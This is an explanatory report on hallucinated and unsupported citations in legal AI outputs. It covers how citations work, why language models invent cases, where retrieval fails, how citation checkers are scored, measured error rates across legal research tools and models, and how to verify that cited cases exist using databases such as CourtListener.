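# Detecting and constraining hallucinations in legal AI outputs

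## Legal citations and the ways a statement can lack support

A hallucination in a legal AI output is a statement by a language model that is false or that its cited source does not support. Lawyers, people who represent themselves and some judges now use these models to answer legal questions and to draft briefs, the written arguments that parties file in court. Some of the resulting errors are fabrications, which are citations to court decisions that do not exist. In 2023, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* over a brief that contained such citations. Other errors are misrepresentations, which cite a real decision for a claim it does not support.

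Courts in the United States decide cases largely by following earlier decisions, so a lawyer who cites a case is telling the judge that another court has already ruled on the point. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that lawyers must at the very least read the authorities they rely on, and so confirm that they exist and are valid. To check a citation properly, a reader has to know everything the writer claims by citing it.

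### What a citation asserts

The example below adapts one from the Georgetown Law Writing Center's *Parentheticals* (2026), a guide for law students. It backs the statement that a court order must be clear before a court can hold anyone in civil contempt for disobeying it:

*In re Dyer*, 322 F.3d 1178, 1191 (9th Cir. 2003) (holding that only a "specific and definite" order can support civil contempt).

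*In re Dyer* is the case name. ("In re" means "in the matter of"; most case names set two parties against each other, as in *Park v. Kim*.) The reporter citation, 322 F.3d 1178, means that the opinion begins on page 1178 of volume 322 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series, a set of bound books published by West. The pincite, 1191, is the page where the reader should find support for the claim. The citation ends with the court, here the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, and the year of the decision. Lee and Teperow (2026), in *Everything You Wanted to Know That The Bluebook Does Not Tell You*, instruct writers to name the court, because the *Federal Reporter* prints opinions from all the federal appeals courts and the volume and page do not show which one decided the case. The court matters because a Ninth Circuit ruling binds the federal trial courts of the western states but can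 only persuade courts elsewhere. The year helps a reader judge how much the rule might have changed since the decision.

The last set of parentheses is the explanatory parenthetical. By writing "holding", the writer asserts that the court decided the point, whereas "noting" would mean only that the court remarked on it. By using quotation marks, the writer asserts that the opinion contains the exact words "specific and definite". Any one of these seven assertions can be false while the other six are true.

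A word placed before a citation, called a signal, changes how much support the writer claims. *Bluebook Signals Explained* (Miller, 2026) explains the signals defined in the *Bluebook*, the standard US citation manual. A citation with no signal means the source directly supports the statement. "See" means the reader must make a small inference. "Cf." introduces a source for a different but analogous point. For example, a writer arguing that a broken leg is a serious medical need might cite a ruling that a broken arm is one. "Contra" marks a source that directly contradicts the statement. A checker that ignores signals will flag a correct "contra" citation as an error, and may accept an analogy where the writer claimed direct support.

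Some citations are not meant to support a statement. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) and three legal analysts sorted citations into three types. Substantive citations offer a case as the basis for a legal rule, so the argument fails if the case does not provide that basis. Procedural citations record what happened to a case on its way through the courts, and secondary citations add background or comparison. About 70% of the citations in the study's two collections, one of court opinions and one of briefs, were substantive.

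Many decisions never reach a printed reporter, so lawyers cite them from a commercial database, in a form such as 1998 WL 98765, at \*2. WL stands for Westlaw, and the star marks a page on the screen. Lee and Teperow also require the docket number and full date for these citations, which lets a checker without a Westlaw subscription search by those details instead.

### Why a model can invent a citation

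A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software picks one, usually from among the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the step. This process does not include checking a list of cases. Training on enormous amounts of text has taught the model the form of a citation very well: a volume number, a reporter abbreviation, a page and a court that fits the reporter. The most likely continuation is also the correct one for a famous case, because the training text repeats the same numbers so often. When a case is obscure, many numbers may be about equally likely, and the model still produces one of them.

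A citation can have the correct form even though the case does not exist, as happened in *Park v. Kim*. A lawyer wanted authority for applying the minimum wage to an injured worker who had no earnings records. She searched, found nothing, and asked ChatGPT, which suggested *Matter of Bourguignon*, supposedly a 2014 decision of New York's Third Department printed at 114 A.D.3d 947. A.D.3d is a real reporter for New York's Appellate Division, and the Third Department is a real part of that court. The judges could not find the case, ordered her to produce a copy, and learned that it did not exist.

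In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala proved that a model whose probabilities match the statistics of its training text must invent arbitrary facts, meaning facts that can't be worked out from other facts, at a rate close to the share of such facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of them occur once, the model should get roughly a fifth of such statements wrong, even when the training data contain no errors. The result fits little-cited cases best. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for errors about facts that occur repeatedly, such as references to books and articles, so invented citations to well-known authorities need another explanation.

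Part of that explanation may lie in how developers test models. A guess can only help on a test that gives no credit for "I don't know", and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Inconsistent wording in the training text can also make a false continuation more likely than the true one, according to research summarised in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026). Case law contains many such inconsistencies. For example, Romig (2022), in the *Indigo Book*, a free citation manual, lists one Georgia decision under two correct citations, 306 Ga. 191 and 830 S.E.2d 169.

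### What retrieval adds, and three places where it fails

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives the model documents before it answers. A search component compares the question with a database, using keywords or numerical representations that place texts of similar meaning close together. It then ranks the results and passes the best matches to the model along with the question. Magesh, Surani and colleagues compare this to an open-book exam in *Hallucination-Free?*. If asked when the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, a model without retrieval has to rely on what it learned in training, while a model with retrieval can copy the year from the database record.

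Magesh and colleagues tested legal research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters between March and May 2024. The products have changed since, but the failures they found still show how the design can go wrong.

Search can fetch the wrong document. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI relied on a source defining "moral turpitude", a similar phrase for an unrelated idea. When asked whether a court should dismiss a wrongful death suit after a plane crash, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI fetched material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the issue was negligence. The system would have needed to do some of the legal analysis before it could search well. A document can also match the question closely but come from the wrong jurisdiction or predate a change in the law.

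The model can misread the right document. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research generated the false claim that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life. The passage it cited describes an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game.

Finally, the model can answer from its training data instead of the retrieved document. Ask Practical Law AI stated that the "undue burden" standard governs abortion regulations, and cited three articles that all discuss the Supreme Court's reversal of that standard in 2022, including one with the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title. Magesh and colleagues warn that a model may follow the much larger body of text from its training over the few pages it has just received, and decades of writing about undue burden would produce this answer. This is only the most likely explanation,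 because outsiders could see which documents the system retrieved but not which passages reached the model.

Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw's tool, where reasoning errors contributed to 61%. Better retrieval would therefore have left most of Westlaw's hallucinations in place.

### Five kinds of citation error

Companies have used the word "hallucination" loosely. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which is fair if the word covers only links to nonexistent cases. Magesh and colleagues point out that, by this standard, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would also be hallucination-free. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real opinion by another judge.

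In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) divide errors more finely, into five types drawn from court cases about faulty filings. The table gives an example of each, all from their work except the wrong pincite, which Verma made by altering a correct citation.

| Error | Example | Text needed to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | A plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". There is no such case. | A complete index of decisions |
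| Mismatched case name | A lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* at 2019 WL 1396975, which is the number of *Dolberry v. Jakob*. | An index that pairs each address with its case name |
| Wrong pincite | A citation to *Technical Resource Services v. Dornier* points to page 1467 for words printed on page 1464. | The opinion, with the reporter's page breaks marked |
| Misquotation | A plaintiff quoted *Chambers v. NASCO* on courts' "inherent power to police themselves". The quotation is not in the opinion. | The exact wording of the whole opinion |
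| Misrepresented content | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for what a defamation plaintiff must show about the words complained of. The opinion does not address the point. | The whole opinion, with the court's ruling distinguished from the parties' arguments |

The wrong pincite has the least evidence from real filings. In the dispute that Liu and colleagues cite for it, the lawyer gave no page at all, rather than a wrong one, and the court warned that it would disregard citations without page numbers. Wrong pages are also awkward to check because reporter page numbers come from commercial publishers, and free copies of opinions often lack them. For example, a notice from the Southern District of New York, a federal trial court, cites *Park v. Kim* as 91 F.4th 610, 614, but the opinion as the judges released it is numbered from 1 to 12, so a reader can't look up page 614 in that copy.

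A misquotation can leave the meaning unchanged. To test checkers, Liu and colleagues planted misquotations in real briefs by swapping one or two words for near-synonyms, so each sentence still described the case accurately but no longer quoted it word for word. Conversely, an accurate quotation can fail a word-for-word search. The *Indigo Book*'s conventions allow a writer to put a changed letter in square brackets and replace omitted words with spaced dots. Some lawyers and judges remove such marks and add "(cleaned up)" after the quotation, as Justice Thomas did in a 2021 Supreme Court opinion.

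The categories overlap, since one citation can contain both a wrong name and a false quotation. The list covers only cases, so it omits invented sections of statutes. It also omits cases that a later court has overruled.

### Contradiction, silence and correct law

A source can fail to support a claim by contradicting it or by not addressing it. In one of the 2024 tests, Westlaw's tool stated that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has had part of the loan money returned, and it cited *Robers v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held the opposite. A citation that Verma altered for his experiment shows the second kind of failure. The passage quotes *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation* on the need to analyse statements in context, but the altered pincite leads to page 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. That page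 is in the right opinion, but it neither establishes nor denies the claim.

Pointing to one sentence is enough to show that a source contradicts a statement, but showing that the source is silent requires searching the whole text. A checker working from a shortened copy may report silence when the support was in the missing part. The verdict also depends on how much text counts as the source. The quoted words are not on page 371 but appear on page 364 of the same opinion, so a checker that reads only the cited page correctly finds no support there, and one that reads the entire case correctly finds it.

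Whether a source supports a claim is separate from whether the claim is good law. Magesh and colleagues illustrate this with the statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The statement is correct, and *Obergefell v. Hodges* supports it. If the same statement cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, the law would still be correct but the citation would be false. Verma reproduces a real filing with a similar error. It quoted *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* for the principle that a lawyer's duty to supervise is "nondelegable". The quotation reflects ideas from a series of opinions in the *Zubulake* litigation, but the cited opinion does not contain the sentence.

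An error is harder to catch when the cited case supports the statement but the law it describes has been overruled. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion regulations with the undue burden test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, and cited a later decision that describes the test, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. *Reynolds* is real and had not been overruled, but the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Comparing the answer with the cited text would not reveal the error. A glance at the citator, the service lawyers use to see how later courts have treated a case, would also miss it, because *Reynolds* carried a favourable symbol even though *Casey* had been overruled.

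Sometimes reading the cited source is enough to reveal the error. Lexis+ AI presented a California decision known as *Arturo D.* as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that overruled it.

Magesh and colleagues' measure covers both questions, because it counts a citation as "grounded" only if it leads to law that governs the legal question asked. Many computer scientists call an answer grounded if it merely agrees with whatever documents the system retrieved. A vendor that describes its answers as grounded could mean either, and the *Casey* answer would fail only the stricter test.

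### Counting a checker's hits and misses

Suppose a brief contains 100 citations, of which 20 have an error, and a checker goes through all of them.

| | Checker flags it | Checker passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation has an error | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Citation is sound | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Recall is the share of real errors that the checker flags (16 of 20, or 80%). Precision is the share of its flags that are real errors (16 of 24, or 67%). The false positive rate is the share of sound citations that it wrongly flags (8 of 80, or 10%). The false entailment rate is the share of unsupported claims that it passes as supported (4 of 20, or 20%, if all 20 errors are unsupported claims). Researchers often combine precision and recall into the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 73% here.

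Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. If the same checker reviews 1,000 citations containing the same 20 errors, it still catches 16, but a false positive rate of 10% produces 98 false alarms among the 980 sound citations, and precision drops to 14%. This affects how far test results carry over to practice. Liu and colleagues planted errors in half of their 1,000 excerpts from briefs, and state that this proportion does not reflect how often errors occur in documents that models write. Their scoring is also lenient about boundaries, since it counts a flag as correct if the flagged text contains the faulty passage or lies inside it.

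Some checkers give each answer a score instead of a yes or no. Researchers often report the AUC for these checkers, which is the chance that a randomly chosen sound answer scores higher than a randomly chosen hallucinated one. If three sound answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two hallucinated ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the sound answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC does not depend on any cutoff, but a user has to choose one before acting on the scores. In this example, a cutoff of 0.5 lets through one of the two hallucinated answers and stops one of the three sound ones.

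## How often legal AI systems make unsupported statements

Published error rates for legal AI range from zero to more than 80%, partly because the systems differ and partly because researchers count errors differently. Some count every answer that contains a false statement, while others count only citations to authorities that do not exist. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, but this count cannot be converted into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers drafted with AI without such errors.

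### Commercial research tools

Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale publicly registered their 202 questions before testing the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools in spring 2024, so they could not choose questions to suit the results. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam courses. Another 70 depended on the jurisdiction or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a mistaken assumption about the law.

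Magesh and colleagues scored every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any false statement, or if it was correct but cited a source that did not support it. They counted refusals as incomplete, along with correct answers that gave no citation for their main points. A fourth scorer, working only from the written rules, rescored 48 of the answers and agreed with the original score 85% of the time.

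| Tool (2024 version) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4, without retrieval | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

The last column, calculated from the other three, changes the ranking. Ask Practical Law AI matches Lexis+ AI at 17% only because it gave so few complete answers. It searches a collection of practice articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, which didn't cover many of the questions. When it gave a complete answer, it was wrong about as often as GPT-4 was without searching any documents.

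Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. One false statement was enough to fail an answer, so longer answers had more chances to fail.

These figures are now out of date. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test. The most substantial independent test since then is *VLAIR* (2025), by the benchmarking company Vals AI. In July 2025, the company put 200 US research questions from large law firms to three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT. It gave the same questions to practising lawyers, who could use any resource except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

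The legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy when they gave a response, and ChatGPT scored 80%. On the overall score, which also covers the quality of sources and presentation, the AI products got 74% to 78% and the lawyers got 69%. The legal products' main advantage over ChatGPT was their sources, which scored six points higher on average.

The scorers gave partial credit, so an answer could lose marks for leaving something out, and an accuracy score of 80% does not mean that 20% of the answers contained hallucinations. Vals AI also tests only products whose makers agree to take part, and lets them withdraw before publication. Legal IT Insider reported in *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* that the market leaders were all missing from the legal research study. LexisNexis had withdrawn from its previous study, which covered seven document tasks such as summarising,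 according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025).

The Vals results therefore do not update the 2024 rates for Lexis or Westlaw. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes a later test in which Thomson Reuters had attorneys review its CoCounsel Legal product on 50 complex tasks, but the company designed that benchmark itself.

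### Invented citations across ChatGPT models

Liu and colleagues at Princeton ran a narrower test alongside their benchmark for citation checkers. They gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 (released in late 2025). The prompts asked for documents similar to ones that courts had flagged for invented citations. Each model had once been the default for free users, so people without a lawyer were most likely to use these models.

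The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, and the researchers looked up each one in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free archive of US court opinions. They counted a citation as hallucinated only if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reporter citation.

By this measure, about 25% of the citations from GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of 2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.001).

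All these rates are lower bounds because they exclude wrong pincites, misquotations and misrepresented content, the other three error types on the researchers' list.

Newer models also put more citations into each document. Suppose a brief contains ten citations, each with the same independent chance of being bad. If that chance is 1.23%, the brief has a 12% chance of containing at least one bad citation. At 6.57%, the brief's chance rises to 49%. A model that cites more cases can therefore produce more faulty briefs even if its error rate per citation stays the same.

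The cases the models cited also changed. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark decisions, with a median of over 500 citations by other sources, while the median for GPT-4o models was as low as 105. Less famous cases are harder for a person to check. Obscurity alone does not explain why GPT-5.1 made more errors, because the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases and had the lowest error rates.

### Precedents are harder than statutes

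An overall hallucination rate can also hide a large difference between kinds of authority. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, collected 189 essay answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. A law graduate checked every mention of a statute or precedent. A mention counted as hallucinated if its name or number matched no real authority, or if the answer's description of it contradicted the original.

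Of 441 mentions of precedents, 295 (66.9%) were hallucinated, compared with 381 of 2,575 mentions of statutes (14.8%). This fits Kalai and Vempala's proof, since textbooks and judgments repeatedly quote the main articles of the major codes, while most precedents appear in far fewer places.

The same study shows why a low rate can mislead. When the prompt contained only the exam question, o3 mentioned 681 authorities in 21 answers and got 236 of them wrong, about 11 per answer. GPT-4o got only 12 wrong, about one for every two answers, largely because it mentioned just 103. Yet the law faculty members who marked the essays gave GPT-4o an average of only 16.2 out of 100, compared with 29.8 for o3.

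Compared with prompts that contained only example essays, putting the relevant statutes in the prompt cut the rate from 30.8% to 22.8% for o3 and from 17.6% to 5.1% for Claude 3 Opus.

### How a low claim rate becomes a high answer rate

Magesh and colleagues calculated their rate per answer, while Liu and colleagues calculated theirs per citation. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), a study from Luxembourg, reports both kinds of rate for the same text. It evaluates eight RAG systems on 149 English questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 French questions about Luxembourg's civil code. Each system combined a search method (BM25, which matches keywords, or E5, which matches meaning) with a model (GPT-4, GPT-5, Llama 3.1 8B or Mixtral 8x7B). All four models now have successors.

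A program called RefChecker split each answer into claims and compared them with a reference answer that a legal expert had approved and with the ten passages the system had retrieved. A claim counted as hallucinated only if neither the reference answer nor any of the passages supported it.

The measured error rate depends heavily on whether claims are checked against the passages as well as the reference answers. In *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) report that for BM25 with GPT-5 on the GDPR, the reference answers supported only 49.6% of the claims. About half the claims would have counted as errors if they had used the reference answers alone, but they also used the passages, and the rate was 1.5%. Checking only the reference answers would unfairly penalize long answers for true points that a short reference answer leaves out. Including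 the passages has the opposite weakness, because a claim can pass by matching a passage about a different legal rule.

Only 1.5% of the claims were hallucinated, but 20.1% of the answers contained at least one, because the answers averaged 17.9 claims each. If each claim has probability *p* of being hallucinated, independently of the others, then an answer with *n* claims contains at least one hallucinated claim with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For these answers, that is 1 − 0.985^17.9, or about 24%. The table shows the same comparison for five of the results.

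| System and source | Claims per answer | Claims hallucinated | Answers with at least one | Predicted if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5, GDPR | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 24% |
| E5 + Mixtral, GDPR | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% | 25% |
| E5 + Llama, GDPR | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% | 60% |
| BM25 + GPT-5, civil code | 7.5 | 1.2% | 8.3% | 9% |
| BM25 + Llama, civil code | 6.1 | 17.9% | 45.8% | 70% |

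The first two systems produce a faulty answer about equally often because Mixtral's claim rate is three times as high, but GPT-5 makes three times as many claims. A buyer would think GPT-5 much safer from the claim rates alone, and would think the two equally safe from the answer rates alone.

Fewer answers contain hallucinations than predicted because errors cluster. For GPT-5 on the GDPR, the gap is wider than the table suggests. The 1.5% is an average of each answer's own rate, so a long answer counts no more than a short one. Pooling all the claims gives 51 hallucinated out of roughly 2,670, or 1.9%. If errors were independent, that rate would put at least one in 29% of answers. The 51 claims fell in 30 of the 149 answers (20%), and half of those 30 contained more than one. Variation in answer length explains a little of the gap. Clustering is strongest in the table's last row, where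 70% of answers would have contained an error if errors were independent.

RefChecker itself makes mistakes. On GDPR claims labelled by a legal expert, it missed about 27% of the supported ones, and its false entailment rate was about 25%. The main study compared each claim with up to eleven texts, and a single mistaken match was enough for the claim to pass, so the true hallucination rates could well be higher.

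The rates also depend on who writes the questions. GPT-4 generated the original set, and a legal expert checked it. When an outside expert wrote 142 new questions, the answer rate for BM25 with GPT-5 on the civil code rose from 8.3% to 33.8%. The new answers were shorter, averaging 4.9 claims instead of 7.5, so length does not explain the increase. Das and colleagues conclude that their main trends carried over to the new questions, but this system had been the best of eight and now tied with one that used Llama.

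### Questions that contain a false premise

Some questions contain a mistake that the system should correct. One in the Luxembourg study asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, although it has no such requirement. Many of the systems explained how the supposed registry worked instead of correcting the mistake.

The outside expert's set included 26 false-premise questions about the GDPR. All six systems that answered them hallucinated more often than on general research questions. For GPT-5 with BM25, the share of faulty answers rose from 15.6% to 30.8%. Four of the six also did worse on false-premise questions about the civil code. GPT-5 with BM25 had made no hallucinated claims on the false-premise questions in the original set, but there were only 13 of them.

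In the Stanford study, by contrast, the tools were most accurate on false-premise questions. The scoring was more generous on these questions, because a tool got credit for refusing to answer as long as its response mentioned finding no relevant sources. Some of the false premises may also have been easier to spot. One question asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels, which is much less plausible than a made-up filing duty in a long regulation.

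Even so, the 2024 tools could miss an obvious mistake in a question. In a trial before the main test, Magesh and colleagues asked Ask Practical Law AI why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the same-sex marriage case. She had joined the majority, but the tool replied that she was concerned about imports of cheap copyrighted works.

A question in a 2025 Vals AI test named the wrong jurisdiction by mistake. Three of the four AI products identified the error, as did the lawyers.

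### Models released since mid-2026

The best recent models now almost never invent Thai statutes. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions drawn from Thai court decisions, with results up to 13 November 2026. It checked whether each cited section existed in a database of Thai statutes, and excluded citations that the database could neither confirm nor rule out.

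Working from memory, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. Small models with downloadable weights did far worse, with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni inventing 53% of its citations. Across all the models, most of the false citations named laws that do not exist. A search tool reduced the rate to zero or nearly zero for all 13 proprietary models. It did not help models that failed to use it. Qwen3-8B, for example, never ran a search and invented 19.2% of its citations.

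These are the lowest rates in any of the studies, but they measure only whether a cited section exists, and they cover only statutes, which were much easier than precedents in the Japanese study. With the search tool, 39% to 64% of the sections each proprietary model cited were ones the court had not relied on. Many of these sections may be relevant, so this is not an error rate, but any that failed to support the answer would not affect the rates above.

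In October 2026, Demir tested newer models on American precedents. He used CaseHOLD, a set of passages from court opinions that each cite a case, with the description of that case's holding removed. The model has to pick the right description from five. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 of the 5,314 items he replaced the right description with a similar one from another case.

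When the right description was missing, the six language models chose a wrong one in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model) of items. In one item about *In re Bernal*, all six chose the same holding from an unrelated case. When the right description was present, none of them answered "none of these" more than 8% of the time, so they were much more likely to choose a description when none was right than to reject them all when one was.

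Demir used cheaper models on low reasoning settings, and a multiple-choice test differs from open research, so these figures do not measure how often a leading model would misdescribe a case in a brief. Newer benchmarks test work closer to open legal research. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) covers long research reports on Chinese law and checks whether each cited source exists, is described faithfully and supports the claim. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) covers agents that research a legal question in several steps, where an early mistake can affect all the later ones.

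## Checking that cited cases exist

A reporter citation gives a case's exact location, so a program can expose many invented cases by checking which case, if any, is there. Proving that a case does not exist is harder, because no database holds every decision.

### From the brief to a verdict

In *Citation Lookup API* (2024), the US nonprofit Free Law Project announced a free service that lets software look up case citations in CourtListener, which the nonprofit runs. Its technical guide, *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, shows how the service works.

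The service first extracts the citations with a program called Eyecite, which scans the text for a volume, a reporter and a page, and records where each citation begins and ends. The service does not look up statutes or law journals. It also skips the short forms "id." (the source just cited) and "supra" (one cited earlier), so a checker has to link these to the full citation.

Next, the service normalises each citation by rewriting it in standard form, so "576 US 644" becomes "576 U.S. 644". Some abbreviations are ambiguous. The "H." in "1 H. 150" could refer to Handy's Ohio Reports, the Hawaii Reports or Hill's New York Reports. Two of those series have a case at that volume and page, so the service returns both cases.

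It then searches the database and returns one of five codes for each citation:

| Code | Meaning | What the checker should do next |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | One case matches | Compare the case names |
| 300 | Several cases match | Use the name, court and year to choose |
| 400 | The reporter is unknown, as in "33 Umbrella 422" | Look for a typing error in the abbreviation |
| 404 | The form is valid but no case matches | Search elsewhere |
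| 429 | The request had more than 250 citations, and this one came after the limit | Send it again |

A program that treated every status code except 200 as a failure would report the 251st citation in a long brief as invented, even if it referred to a real case such as *Brown v. Board of Education*.

A match shows only that some case has that number, so the checker still has to compare the names. Requiring identical names does not work, because lawyers abbreviate them. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) describes a journalist's trial of one commercial checker, which rejected real citations for this reason, including *Detroit Free Press Inc. v. U.S. Dep't of Justice*. A checker can expand the abbreviations and accept names that are similar enough. But if it is too lenient, it will confuse criminal cases, thousands of which begin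 with "United States v." and differ only in the defendant's surname.

### A real page with the wrong name

Liu and colleagues give this example of a citation with the wrong name:

*In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993).

Page 348 of volume 995 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series, is a real page in *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, an appeal about whether a trial judge should have combined 48 asbestos cases. The Second Circuit decided *Malcolm* in 1993, so the false citation has the correct court and year for that page, and only the case name doesn't match.

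*Malcolm* begins on page 346, according to Quimbee's *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co*, a summary for law students. A database that lists cases by their first page may therefore find nothing at 348. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, CourtListener's lookup found nothing at 130 S. Ct. 608, a page inside *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, but found the case at its first page, 599. So the same false citation can come back as "wrong name" from one database and "not found" from another. After a failed lookup, a checker should find out which case covers the page.

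It should also search for the name, court and year without the number, in case the writer gave a real case the wrong number. Lawyers made such mistakes long before they used AI. In briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, Liu and colleagues found 216 F.3d 659 where the lawyer meant 276 F.3d 659, and 587 U.S. 460 where the lawyer meant 567 U.S. 460. They also found *Plyler v. Doe*, a well-known Supreme Court case, misspelled as "Plyer".

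### Searching elsewhere

One brief cited *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, an unpublished decision of a South Carolina federal court. CourtListener had no match for the Westlaw number. A search agent (a model that chooses its own searches and reads the results) then searched the web and found a document from a 2014 federal case in Pennsylvania that cited the decision by the same number. Google Scholar returned nothing. The agent accepted the citation, reasoning that free databases often lack unpublished decisions.

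If that document dates from 2014, a chatbot can't have invented the citation, but it might have invented one that appears only in recent filings. Courts also quote invented citations when they sanction the lawyers who used them. A web search for *Matter of Bourguignon*, the invented case in *Park v. Kim*, can lead to the opinion explaining that nobody could find it, and a program that only counts search results could take that opinion as confirmation that the case exists.

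If free sources do not settle whether a case exists, the checker can try Westlaw or Lexis, and then the docket of the court that supposedly decided it. Some citations will remain unresolved, so the checker needs a third verdict besides "real" and "invented". In their Thai study, Akarajaradwong and colleagues used one for ministerial regulations and amending acts, which they could not verify against their collection of statutes.

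### What the databases cover

Free Law Project's *Case Law* estimates that CourtListener has over nine million decisions, including more than 99.9% of the precedential case law published in the United States. But when Liu and colleagues used CourtListener to look up 27,949 different citations from federal appeals briefs, it did not find 2,854 of them (10.2%).

Both figures can be right, because "precedential" excludes many decisions. Courts mark many of their decisions as unpublished, which usually means they do not bind later courts. Lawyers still cite these decisions, often by a Westlaw or Lexis number, and most of the 2,854 missing citations were of this kind. CourtListener may have some of these opinions without their Westlaw or Lexis numbers, so a search by case name or docket number can succeed when a citation lookup fails.

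CourtListener may also return "not found" for the reporter citation of a recent published decision, such as one from 2021, even when it has the full text. Palin (2026), in *Free Law Project Is Scanning America's Case Law*, explains that CourtListener collects new opinions from court websites almost as soon as they appear, before a printed volume has given them a page number. For older cases, it has the numbers from books that Harvard's law library digitised, but that collection ends in 2018. Free Law Project is scanning later volumes to fill the gap. By April 2026 it had scanned 200,000 pages, with a target of 2.5 million by the autumn. About 20 states avoid the problem by numbering their own decisions when they release them.

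Westlaw and Lexis have many of the unpublished decisions, as well as the printed page numbers, but they have gaps too. *Missing Decisions* (2021) compared the two databases with the federal appeals courts' own counts of cases decided on the merits. In most circuits, at least 25% of those decisions, mainly unpublished ones, were in neither database. An unpublished appeals decision may therefore exist even if it is missing from Westlaw.

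A failed CourtListener lookup is weak evidence that a citation is invented. Suppose a brief has 100 citations, two of them invented. Both will be missing from CourtListener. If 10.2% of real citations are missing too, that adds about ten of the other 98, so about ten of the 12 missing citations are real.

The form of the citation changes these odds. CourtListener should have nearly every published case from before 2018, so if a reporter citation to a 1995 decision is missing, the citation probably contains an error, but a missing Westlaw number means very little. A checker that reports "not found" for both without distinguishing them will flag a long list of citations, most of them sound.

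Database coverage affects research on hallucinations as well as checks of individual briefs. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues that the coverage of the reference database determines the hallucination rate a study reports. If a study counts every citation missing from its database as invented, its rate will include real cases that the database lacks.

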